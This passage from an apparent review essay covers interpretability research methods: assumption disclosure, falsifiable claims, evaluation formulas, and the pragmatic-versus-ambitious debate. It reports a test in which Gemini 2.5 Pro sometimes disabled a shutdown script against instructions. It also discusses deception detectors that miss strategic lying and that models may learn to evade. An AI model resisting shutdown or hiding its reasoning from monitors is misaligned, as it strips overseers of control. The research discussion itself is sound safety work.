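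Lin and Liu argue that researchers tend to notice unstated assumptions only when later research contradicts them. They cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that an SAE finds the model's own set of features. Lin and Liu say the earlier SAE papers relied on that assumption without stating it.

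The audit is weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Even in a random sample of ten papers, finding no dedicated section would be compatible with up to about 26% of all papers having one (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Some of the coding is also debatable. The IOI paper is coded as having no test that could prove its claim false, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported a large gap.

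Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and basic details. They report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions. This result means little because the coders didn't read the main text, where such a section would be. 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether the papers disclosed assumptions.

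The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Under the proposed rules, a paper would state in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text would number the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the sentiment latent, the list might be:

1. No other latent, and no part of the reconstruction error, carries the sentiment that the model uses.
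2. Setting the latent to zero does not open a new route to the answer.
3. The logit difference between "positive" and "negative" reflects the model's decision.

A reader could then see that keeping the reconstruction error during the edit does not test the first assumption. Authors could easily avoid the rules by avoiding causal language, but they would then have to give up the causal claim. Lin and Liu also recognise that the list could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check whether it has any substance.

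### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) proposes three requirements for claims from any method. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong, because otherwise nobody can rely on it to fix a fault. It should be reproducible across runs and small changes so that people can use it to detect bad reasoning behind a good answer. It should also predict problems before anyone has seen them.

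Their example of hidden bad reasoning is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one neuron causes the masculine form, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Telling these apart requires data that breaks the pattern, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

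Lee and colleagues think steering with SAE latents often falls short of these requirements because it has side effects and produces inconsistent results. They cite a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat data and did not generalise to ordinary web text.

A successful prediction also needs a baseline, because people can often guess what a model will do without any explanation. Barez and colleagues propose measuring the difference:

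utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people correctly predict the model's label for 70% of new reviews after reading the explanation of the sentiment latent and 66% without reading it, the explanation raises their accuracy by four percentage points.

This is one measure in a framework that covers faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five, so that no one can report only the most favorable. They concede that this takes a lot of resources, that thresholds may be arbitrary and that other formulas may be equally good.

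One formula for specificity divides the size of an edit's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. An edit with an effect of 2 on sentiment and 0.5 on each of two controls scores 2/3 ≈ 0.67. With ten such controls, the same edit scores 2/7 ≈ 0.29. Specificity scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use comparable controls.

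### Should methods have to win at a task?

These rules concern whether a claim is true, not whether it was worth investigating. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why their team now judges its research mainly by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems with today's models that stand in for goals with future ones. The team starts with simple methods such as prompting and turns to complex ones only if those fail.

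Their best argument is that researchers can easily fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, partly on designs that lowered reconstruction error, without knowing what a lower but non-zero error meant. They say they learned far more from tasks such as probing for harmful intent, where results could clearly show they were wrong.

Simple methods can also be enough. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. In that setting, a clear instruction was enough to stop this behaviour. The result is weaker evidence that confusion was the cause,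 because a model that preferred to keep running but obeyed explicit orders would have behaved the same way.

Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic approach on similar grounds. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues recognise this danger, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They propose to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, including by testing on different data. Joshi and colleagues want to know in advance which assumption could fail, but they admit that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

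Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares behavioural tests to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Future AI systems may also be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

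A reply to Gao's post adds that using a detector gives a model an incentive to hide what the detector looks for, and that deeper understanding may be harder to evade. A more sceptical reply argues that no person could fully understand a model that has absorbed so much detail about the world, and that self-repair and attention heads that oppose the right answer make even approximate explanations hard to trust.

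Gao still favours measurement. One proposed test replaces activations with values simulated from their written explanations and checks whether the model still performs well. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so Gao suggests starting with weaker ones and gradually making them harder. As a sign of progress, Gao cites circuits of only around six attention channels and neurons that explain behaviours about as complex as the IOI task. The IOI circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. But the simpler circuits come from models trained from scratch to have few connections, so they do not show that an existing model can be explained as simply.

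### Research without a task

Understanding might also pay off in ways that no current task could measure. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, gives the example of Galileo's telescope, which the Venetian Senate valued because it could reveal distant ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point it at the sky, but he did, and he saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because people can inspect every step of its computation.

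One success does not show how often curiosity pays off, since people rarely tell stories about projects that led nowhere. A reader also objected that Galileo hoped to inform the great scientific debates of his time and was not idly curious. Bau agreed and added that context to the essay. That aim brings the example closer to the pragmatic view, since observations of Jupiter could support or undermine a theory even though they had no practical use.

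Nanda and colleagues agree that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries and that some of the field should pursue it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it. They recommend exploring for a fixed period and then running a test. The test can check understanding, for example with a prediction that would be surprising if the explanation were wrong. They also report that Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way.

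The more recent statements differ less from one another. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to name a decision that their findings would change, carry it out and show that it beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning. They do not require this of every study, and they credit the IOI paper with laying groundwork for later research even though it recommended no action. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that neither the pragmatic nor the ambitious approach is always better.

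Orgad and colleagues also argue that a successful application is evidence that an explanation reflects real model behaviour. Fact editing, one of the successes they list, is a poor example because the editing method ROME works well even in layers where causal tracing did not locate the fact.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests training an AI assistant on tasks that require knowledge of the model's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention, and designing the assistant so that people can extract what it has learned. An assistant trained to predict the label of a film review might succeed by reading the review, as text-only models did in the tests of verbalisers. It would be harder to predict from the text alone which reviews will change label when a particular latent is set to zero.
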